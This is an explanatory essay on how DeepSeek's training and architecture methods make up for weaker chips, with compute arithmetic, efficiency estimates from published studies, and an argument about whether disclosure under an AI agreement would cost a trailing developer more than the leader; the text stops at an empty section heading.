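# Training efficiency as a trailing AI developer's secret, and what disclosure would cost it

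## What does it mean to make up for weaker hardware with better methods?

An AI developer with fewer or weaker chips can partly make up for it with training methods that get more out of each chip. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its models of December 2024 and January 2025 were broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. DeepSeek reported that it trained on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export rules.

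A company that makes up for weaker hardware with better training methods may have reason to keep those methods secret. If an international agreement on AI obliged it to show how it trains its models, a competitor with more chips could adopt the same methods and regain the full advantage of its hardware. The leader here means the developer or state with the most capable models and, in these cases, the most computing power. A trailing developer is behind the leader in capability and short of computing power. The worry is that disclosure hurts the trailing developer more than the leader, and testing this requires measuring hardware and methods on the same scale.

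### Counting compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, a computer passes text through the model in small pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compares the model's guess at each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters a little. The usual estimate of what this costs is

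C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of training, traces the formula to work on scaling at OpenAI in 2020.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more, which brings the total to three times the forward pass. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, applies this factor of 3. The paper leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, because it typically takes less than a tenth of the compute in the models covered.

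Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, a small routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so N has to be the number of active parameters. According to *UberWeb* (2026), a model called Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, with 13 billion active on each token. Its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same paper puts Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, at 1.7 × 10²⁴. Trinity Large took less compute to train even though it has fifty times as many parameters. If all 400 billion had been active on every token, it would have needed about 31 times as much compute.

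The formula is an approximation, and *Hugging Carbon* puts its constant anywhere from 5 to 8, depending on the model's design. The formula also covers only training on a fixed body of text. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts this computation separately, as one forward pass to generate the attempts, another for a reference model to process them, and then the usual training operations. If the reference model is the same size, the total is roughly 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6.

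The formula has a more important omission for a developer short of chips. It counts the operations a model needs, not the time chips take to perform them. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the formula instead of measured chip time so that its figures do not vary with the details of the software. But those details matter a great deal to a trailing developer, because chips that sit waiting for data from other chips perform fewer operations per hour than they could. A developer can get by with weaker hardware by finding a method that needs fewer operations, or by keeping its chips busier so that they perform more. DeepSeek worked on both, but only the first approach changes C.

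### From compute to capability

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write this as a function, p = f(b), where b is the compute budget and p is the performance of the resulting model. A separate function gives the amount of compute a developer can buy with its money, which depends on the price and quality of chips. Chip restrictions reduce that amount, and better algorithms can offset the reduction by getting more performance from the compute the developer has.

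Performance in this model means something directly measurable, such as the error in predicting the next token. Capability means what an AI model can do in the world, such as solve coding problems. Pilz and colleagues note that capability can appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly. All the arithmetic that follows therefore calls for some caution, because a developer with twice the compute does not have an AI model that is twice as capable in any obvious sense.

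An improvement in efficiency lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, or a higher level with the compute it already has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in both ways. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect, and they point out that the same improvement produces both at once. It brings last year's best models within reach of smaller developers and lets the largest build more capable ones.

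A method's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely by comparing a new method with an old one that uses compute C. If the new method reaches the same performance with compute C/f(C), its multiplier at that scale is f(C). With a multiplier of 4, a result that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10²⁴.

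The notation f(C) shows that the multiplier can depend on C, the amount of compute. When it does, the gain is called scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues found such a gain when they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so applying this pattern to large models is a long extrapolation. They also found that multiplying separate gains together can give the wrong total. The individual gains from the changes they tested implied a combined factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. Anyone who estimates a trailing developer's advantage by combining the gains from each of its techniques is therefore likely to overstate it.

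Effective compute is physical compute times the multiplier from better methods. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms were worth another factor of 3, for a combined 13.8. The same calculation can compare two developers at one moment.

Suppose the leader trains with 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the trailing developer with 2 × 10²⁵, a hardware gap of 5 to 1. If the leader's present methods are the baseline, with a multiplier of 1, and the trailing developer's methods have a multiplier of 4, the trailing developer's effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the gap shrinks to 1.25 to 1. If the leader then learned those methods and got the same multiplier from them, the gap would return to 5 to 1.

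| | Leader's effective compute | Trailing developer's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods secret | 10 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 |
| Leader gets half the factor (2) | 20 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| Leader gets the full factor (4) | 40 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 |

Which row of the table applies depends on portability, the share of a method's benefit that survives its transfer to another developer's chips, software and staff. The trailing developer's own effective compute is the same in every row, so disclosure doesn't reduce what it can build. The developer loses only relative position, though that loss may still be large. Pilz and colleagues observe that where AI models compete directly for a fixed prize, even a small lead in performance can bring outsized rewards.

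### Unequal chips and the case for disclosure

The hardware gap is partly the result of American policy. In October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, citing military uses (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). According to CSIS, the first version of the rule covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of the connections between chips, so Nvidia reduced the connection speed and sold the resulting A800 and H800 to China until the government tightened the rule in October 2023. The most recent tightening took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to the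 law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips are also expensive, and many developers outside China are short of them too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

An agreement on AI might ask developers to disclose their models and training for two reasons. The first is to share information about risks. Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design biological weapons, will probably appear first in the models of developers with the most compute. They want those developers to evaluate their models for such risks and share information about them. The second reason is that governments that had agreed on limits couldn't safely take each other's word.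 If a treaty capped training compute, an inspector using the formula above to check compliance would need the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, both of which are facts about how the developer trained the model. The cap would also become outdated, because better methods get more capability out of the same number of FLOP every year. To find out how much more, an inspector would have to ask about the methods themselves.

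Disclosure can mean giving such information to a rival, to an inspector or to the public, and the three have very different consequences. It can also be partial. A developer that releases an open-weight model lets anyone download the trained parameters but may reveal nothing about the data and code used to produce them.

The worry that inspection favours the stronger side is older than AI. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would control atomic energy, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working effectively. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States gave up little and could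 still withdraw (they call this a "hidden U.S. veto"). The Soviet Union, which was already building a bomb, demanded that disarmament come first, and the plan was never adopted.

### The argument

Applied to AI training, the worry becomes an argument with five premises.

1. The trailing developer offsets part of its shortage of compute with better methods. In the example this is the multiplier of 4. The methods must really be its own. If much of the gain comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, then it rests on the leader's work and there is less of a secret to lose.

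2. The leader does not already know those methods. CSIS reports a mixed picture for DeepSeek: American firms had independently discovered some of its innovations and kept quiet about them, while others were new. Methods that the trailing developer has already published do not count here either, since the leader can simply read about them.

3. The disclosure that the agreement requires would reveal the methods to the leader. This depends on how negotiators draft the agreement, because some forms of inspection expose far more than others.

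4. The leader could use the methods at least as well as the trailing developer does. CSIS found American firms adapting DeepSeek's techniques within weeks or months of their publication. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who holds that companies typically put savings of this kind into training smarter models and do not pocket the money. The premise requires high portability, or else a scale-dependent gain that grows with compute and so makes up for what the transfer loses.

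5. The leader's own disclosures would not repay the loss. Suppose that both sides disclosed everything and that each could use all of the other's methods equally well. Their multipliers would then be the same, and the ratio of effective compute would go back to the ratio of physical compute, which is 5 in the example. The trailing developer loses from this exchange if its methods had previously held the ratio below 5. It gains if the leader had the better methods overall, because the ratio would then have started above 5. So the premise assumes either that the trailing developer is ahead on methods, or that the leader would disclose less, or that what the leader disclosed would be of little use to a developer with few chips.

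Conclusion: disclosure costs the weaker side more than the stronger one.

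## How do DeepSeek's methods get more out of fewer chips?

A large model needs arithmetic, memory for its parameters and intermediate results, and communication between chips, because no single chip can hold the whole model. A shortage of any one leaves the others idle. Most of DeepSeek's methods save at least one of them, sometimes by using more of another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the older methods. V3, released in December 2024, is long out of date, but later models keep much of its design, and DeepSeek reported V3's training cost in unusual detail.

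### Using a small part of the model at a time

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. All but three of its 61 layers contain 256 sub-networks, called experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and picks the 8 with the highest scores.

This saves arithmetic, since training with all 671 billion parameters active would have taken 18 times as many operations. An ordinary model of that size would presumably have performed better than V3, so the fair comparison is with a smaller ordinary model that performs equally well. V3's compute multiplier should therefore be less than 18.

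The design saves no memory, since the chips must hold every expert in case a token needs it. It also adds communication, because DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips and tokens constantly travel between them. If the router favours a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the rest wait. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias when the expert has too much work and raising it when the expert has too little. The bias affects which experts are chosen, but not how much their outputs count.

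### Shrinking the cache

When a model generates text, attention relates each new token to the earlier ones. Every layer computes a "key" and a "value" for each token. Roughly, the key determines which later tokens draw on this one, and the value is the information they get from it. The model stores keys and values to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory when texts are long or there are many users.

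V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which caches a compressed summary of each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. V3 has 128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, about 57 times fewer. Many models already save memory by letting groups of heads share keys and values. A common version with eight groups would store 2,048 numbers, about 3.6 times as many as V3. The smaller cache helps mainly when running the model, where the cache is a bottleneck, and much less in training.

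### Calculating with shorter numbers

Developers had usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. V3's training used 8-bit numbers for most of its multiplications, which in theory doubles their speed. Shorter numbers also use less memory and are faster to send. The compute C stays the same, but each operation takes less time.

Because 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, a single very large entry in a matrix can push the small ones down to zero if the whole matrix shares one scale. DeepSeek gave a separate scale to every group of 128 intermediate results and every block of 128 × 128 parameters. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 terms. To limit these errors, DeepSeek's software moves the running total to more precise circuits on the same chip after every 128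 terms. DeepSeek kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision. To check the method, it trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. The training error with 8-bit numbers stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

### Hiding the communication

The export rules had weakened the H800's communication with other chips. DeepSeek ran the chips in servers of eight, with links that carried 160 gigabytes per second inside a server and 50 between servers. Sending tokens to experts on other servers took about as long as the computation, so if the chips had alternated between the two, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

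DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, in which a chip computes on one batch of text while it exchanges data for another. The schedule pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another and breaks both into short stages, so that the chip doesn't sit idle while data is in transit. In exchange, each chip must hold two copies of its share of the parameters in memory, and 20 of the H800's 132 processing units do nothing but move data. DeepSeek wrote part of the communication code in low-level instructions for Nvidia chips. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic on the slowest links.

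None of these methods alone explains V3's efficiency. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes the company's success to many incremental improvements, combined with in-house expertise and a well-planned purchase of chips. It adds that DeepSeek still needed highly sophisticated hardware, which it obtained through gaps and delays in the export rules.

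### What V3 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the main training took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), or about 54 days on that cluster. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

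For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11.5 times as much as V3. DeepSeek tested both base models itself and judged V3 the strongest open model of the time, especially in code and mathematics. So V3 matched or beat Llama with less than a tenth of the arithmetic. This is good evidence of a large gain over one well-documented competitor, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any single method, and the two companies used different data. Llama also may not have been the most efficient American model of its day.

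The $5.576 million often quoted as the cost of creating V3 covers only its final training run. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure is GPU-hours times rent, it also excludes salaries and the price of acquiring data. V3 learned part of its reasoning by distillation from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the table of costs doesn't include that model's training. The figure is comparable with the cost of another developer's final training run, but not with another developer's budget.

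The missing research costs matter for disclosure because a rival that learns a finished method doesn't have to pay for the experiments that led to it.

### R1 and learning from checkable answers

DeepSeek built R1, released in January 2025, from V3's base model by adding reinforcement learning on math and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. It first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of worked examples, then applied the reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned on a selection of good answers from that stage, and finished with reinforcement learning on a wider range of requests.

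The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each problem. An answer with score r gets the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so correct answers get an advantage of about 1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Older methods use a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer to expect. The group mean does that job for free and saves the second network's memory and arithmetic. In addition, a program that checks answers replaces much of the human grading.

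### Attention over a million tokens

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and V4-Flash with 284 billion (13 billion active). Both can process a million tokens of text at once. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this capacity matters most for agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Each tool result lengthens the text, and with ordinary attention the model has to compare every later token with all the text before it.

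DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two forms of attention that alternate from layer to layer:

- **Compressed sparse attention** merges the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one, with weights that the model learns. A small network then scores the merged entries using cheap 4-bit arithmetic, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones. A million tokens leave 250,000 entries, of which V4-Pro uses 1,024 at a time.
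- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves about 7,800. That is few enough for the model to attend to all of them.

Compression blurs detail, so each layer also looks at the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

At a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed to generate each token. V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOP and 7% of the cache. Part of the FLOP reduction comes from using numbers with fewer bits, because DeepSeek converted all operations into 8-bit equivalents. The FLOP saving also depends on long texts. On a short question, where attention takes little compute, V4-Pro needs about a third more arithmetic than V3.2 because it has 49 billion active parameters to V3.2's 37 billion.

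### Residual connections, Muon and 4-bit experts

V4's other main changes have different purposes. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer, an arrangement called a residual connection. V4 has four parallel streams, and at each layer the model mixes them:

X′ = B X + C F(A X)

Here X is the four streams and F is the layer. A, B and C are small sets of weights (C doesn't mean compute here). A combines the streams into the layer's input, C distributes the output among them, and B mixes the streams with one another. Earlier versions of this design let B take any values, and DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many such layers in a row. In V4, B can't have negative entries, and each of its rows and columns must add up to 1. A matrix like this can't amplify the signal, and neither can the product of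 many of them, so the constraint holds through the whole depth of the model.

DeepSeek uses these connections because they make the model more capable, not because they save resources directly. They lengthen each stage of training by 6.7%, so they improve efficiency overall only if their compute multiplier exceeds roughly 1.07.

Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. The usual optimizer, AdamW, treats every parameter separately. Muon takes a whole matrix of proposed changes and evens it out, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the rest. It writes the matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction, and replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. According to DeepSeek, training then converges faster and more stably, which saves computation. Muon also saves memory because it keeps one running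 average per parameter, while AdamW keeps two. But Muon needs whole matrices, which developers normally split among many chips, so DeepSeek had to devise a new way to divide the work.

In its report, DeepSeek credits Jordan and colleagues (2024) for Muon and Liu and colleagues (2025) for some of the adjustments. Part of V4's efficiency therefore comes from published work that any rival could already use.

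Finally, V4 stores its experts' parameters in 4 bits. The experts make up most of the model, so this greatly reduces the memory it needs. DeepSeek introduced the 4-bit format during post-training so that the model could adapt to the rounding. The format doesn't yet speed up arithmetic, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

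### V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash on 10 September as the smallest model of a new family and began to phase out V4-Pro in its favour. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 552 billion parameters in the model's main network, of which only 8 billion are active while it processes a prompt and 16 billion while it generates text.

The difference comes from a design called a causal encoder-decoder. The model has 40 layers, and the upper 20 take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20. When reading a prompt, the model can therefore skip the upper half for almost all tokens, which nearly halves the arithmetic. This suits agents, which read far more than they write. The design alone does not shrink the cache. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) derives this result for a simplified version.

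The memory savings come from other changes. Groups of layers now share one set of cache entries, and the model stores most of those entries in 4 bits. These changes cut the main cache to 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's, so a million tokens take up less than a gigabyte. V4.1-Flash also drops heavily compressed attention, so V4's alternation between two attention mechanisms was evidently not essential.

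Another addition, Engram, is a set of look-up tables for sequences of two to four tokens. The tables hold 196 billion more parameters, but the model looks these up and does not have to compute with all of them. They can be stored in a server's ordinary memory, which leaves the scarcer memory on the AI chips free.

### Savings in training

Most of the gains in V4 and V4.1 concern the cost of running a model. The training formula gives a different picture:

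| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute to train as V3, even though it takes far less compute to run on long texts. The last row uses 16 billion because every token passes through all the layers in training. The formula leaves out attention, which matters more for V4-Pro than it did for V3 because V4's training texts grew from 4,000 tokens to a million.

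The table still shows progress in training. V4-Flash took a quarter less compute to train than V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base model beat that of V3.2, which is the same size as V3, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek also rates V4.1-Flash's base model as comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. If the two are equal, the compute needed to reach that level fell by a factor of about 2.2 in under five months.

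It is unclear how much of this factor comes from better architecture. DeepSeek partly credits better training data. It also says that V4.1-Flash's post-training used no new algorithms and that all the important changes were in how it produced data and practice tasks. A rival that learned only the model's design would miss this part of the gain.

Anything that makes a model cheaper to run also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model has to write enormous numbers of attempts during this stage of training. DeepSeek uses the 4-bit parameters for these attempts, and its faster method of exchanging data between experts nearly doubles speed in the most favourable cases.

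### The move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek may soon have to make its methods work on quite different hardware, Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a 3 November report in the Chinese newspaper *STAR Market Daily*, which cites several industry sources. Until now, DeepSeek has used Ascend chips mainly to run finished models. Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) reports that the plan covers pre-training, the long first stage that uses most of the compute. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) gives 2027 as the target for training.

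Accounts of the plan differ. Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an analysis for investors, cites a report in *The Information* that pre-training on the Ascend 950DT could start as early as the end of 2026. It also cites a September Bloomberg report that DeepSeek would buy at least 160,000 of these chips, mainly to run models, and keep training on Nvidia's.

The closest thing to a trial so far came in June, when a team led by Huawei post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the news to the Shenzhen government. The run is weak evidence about pre-training, because post-training took less than 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours, though DeepSeek has since expanded that stage. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*,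 says that Chinese chips do well at running models but struggle with the more complex job of training them. Huawei has trained its own 718-billion-parameter model on a large Ascend cluster, where, according to Huxiu, the chips reached about 41% of their theoretical speed.

By Huxiu's figures, a 950DT performs 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, 22% as many as Nvidia's B200. Its links carry 2 terabytes per second, slightly more than the B200's. The H800 was nearly the reverse, with a strong processor and weak links.

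Are the links fast enough? In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company derives a condition for hiding communication completely. Let F be a chip's speed in operations per second and B the speed of its links in bytes per second. Each time a token visits an expert, the chip performs 6hd operations and sends 3h bytes, where h is the width of the token's representation and d the inner width of the expert. Communication fits behind computation if

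F / B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

For V4-Pro, d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. Huxiu reports that in tests on Ascend chips, DeepSeek's communication software collected the experts' results at 347 gigabytes per second with 8 chips and 278 with 128. Even at the lower speed, F / B is about 3,600, well within the limit. This suggests that V4's design could tolerate Ascend's links, but the result may not hold for a whole cluster because the tests used preliminary firmware and a single closely linked group of chips.

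Reliability may be a bigger problem. Huawei says a cluster of 1,000 chips runs for an average of 300 hours between failures. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 16,000 would have one about every 19 hours. DeepSeek would then need software that isolates faults and resumes training quickly. Nvidia's customers have had years to develop software of this kind.

### General ideas and tuning for particular chips

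DeepSeek's move to Huawei's Ascend chips shows which of its methods depend on the chip. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its software libraries on 30 September. The libraries include code for multiplying matrices, computing attention and exchanging data between experts. DeepSeek had to adapt this code to Huawei's processors, whereas the mathematical design of a model is the same on any chip.

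| Method | What it saves | General or chip-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | General |
| Latent and compressed attention | Cache memory; the compressed forms also save arithmetic on long texts | General |
| Causal encoder-decoder | Arithmetic when reading prompts | General |
| Constrained residual connections | Nothing directly; they improve the model | General |
| Muon | Arithmetic and memory in training | General, but dividing the work among chips takes engineering |
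| GRPO | Memory and arithmetic of a second network | General |
| 8-bit training | Time, memory and communication | General idea; corrections tuned to the H800 |
| 4-bit experts | Memory | General idea; any gain in speed depends on the chip |
| Overlapping communication | Waiting time | General idea; code tuned to the chip |
| Limit of four servers per token | Communication | Tuned to DeepSeek's H800 cluster |

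Tuning of this kind loses its value when the hardware changes. DeepSeek removed the four-server limit in V4. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H800's, have built-in support for the fine-grained scaling that DeepSeek had to program itself, so a leader with those chips would gain little from that part of the code. The idea of overlapping carries over to other hardware much better. DeepSeek tested V4's version on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and it ran ordinary workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that don't overlap.

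The general ideas behind DeepSeek's advantage are therefore easier to transfer than its tuned code, and they take only a few pages of equations to explain. The code is longer and harder to write, but it is most valuable to developers with the same chips. If DeepSeek does move its training to Ascend chips, its newest code will be of little direct use to American developers.

### What the reports leave out

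DeepSeek's reports explain the architecture in enough detail for a competent team to rebuild it, and DeepSeek also publishes the trained parameters. They are much less complete about how to arrive at an equally good model:

- **Data mixtures.** DeepSeek names the main kinds of text in V4's training data, such as web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, but not their proportions. For V3 it reports only that it raised the share of mathematics and programming.
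- **Hardware and cost.** V3's report gives the number of chips, the GPU-hours and an estimate of cost. The main text of *DeepSeek-V4* gives none of these, so nobody can calculate from it how busy DeepSeek kept its chips.
- **Failed experiments.** The reports mostly describe what worked. DeepSeek does mention some failures, for example that coarser scaling of intermediate results made 8-bit training unstable, but there is no record of everything it tried or what the attempts cost.
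- **The contribution of each method.** V4's evaluations compare whole models. DeepSeek credits the improvement over V3.2 to architecture, data and training together, so a reader can't tell which changes were worth the trouble.

DeepSeek may not know some of what is missing either. During V4's training, the error repeatedly spiked, and going back to an earlier state did not stop the spikes from recurring. DeepSeek published two remedies that it found, but admits that it doesn't fully understand why they work. One limits extreme values inside the experts, and the other uses a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose experts whenever a spike starts.

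## How much of the hardware gap have better methods closed?

DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the training compute, but that is only one pair of models, and Meta may simply have been wasteful. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in performance came from compute, how much from progress shared by all developers, and how much from the particular developer.

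### What the developer adds

Performance here means the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for lucky guesses. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute with the formula 6 × N × D and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

The score y is a fraction between 0 and 1. The left side is its log-odds, which stretches the scale near the top, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The period term covers progress common to the whole field. Ten major developers each have their own term, and small developers are the baseline. The remainder is specific to each model.

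The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. A developer's term v therefore does as much for the score as multiplying compute by 10^(v/β). DeepSeek's term is 0.282, which gives

M = 10^(0.282 / 0.789) ≈ 2.3

A typical small developer would need 2.3 times as much compute as DeepSeek to get the same score, and 60.5 times as much as Microsoft.

DeepSeek's figure is very uncertain. Its term has a standard error of 0.224, so if β is treated as exact, a 95% interval for the multiplier runs from about 0.6 to about 8. The data are consistent with DeepSeek being no more efficient than a small developer.

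The argument about disclosure also requires comparing DeepSeek with the leader, not with small developers. The same conversion gives multipliers of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 6 for Google, and DeepSeek's is the lowest of the ten. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are no more reliable than DeepSeek's, but if taken at face value, they suggest that other developers could have learned little from DeepSeek.

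DeepSeek does better when Mertens and colleagues rerun the regression on only the 61 major-developer models with the most compute. Converting those results in the same way makes DeepSeek about 7 times as efficient as Meta, level with Google, and a quarter as efficient as OpenAI. The figure for Meta fits the comparison between V3 and Llama reasonably well. Neither version of the regression puts DeepSeek ahead of OpenAI.

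Mertens and colleagues call a developer's term "secret sauce", but they include high-quality data, teacher models and good engineering in it, so it doesn't show how much comes from secret methods. Teacher models are a particular problem, because a small model that learned from a large one's outputs looks very efficient if nobody counts the compute that went into the large one. The term is also fixed for the whole period, so any improvement a developer made between 2023 and 2025 ends up in the remainder.

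Even after the regression accounted for developer and period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. Models from the same company presumably draw on much the same secrets, so a single multiplier per company is a crude description of what the company knows.

The sample is also old, ending in March 2025. It excludes reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because the data don't include the compute they use to do this. It therefore omits R1 and everything DeepSeek has released since.

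### Compute at the frontier

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the top model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the top model of the last, GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model-specific remainder subtracted 1.3.

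This calculation depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵, about sixty times lower. If Epoch is right and nothing else in the regression changes, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 1.5, which is 60% of the rise. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but methods would matter much more than in the headline result.

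Epoch's estimate is also uncertain. Epoch worked backward from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. The method also assumes a typical level of efficiency, which makes the result hard to use for measuring efficiency.

Methods clearly matter a great deal below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score about 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Developers can evidently repeat an old result with far less compute, which helps a trailing developer catch up. This drop in compute is weaker evidence that such a developer could take the lead.

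### Estimates for individual models

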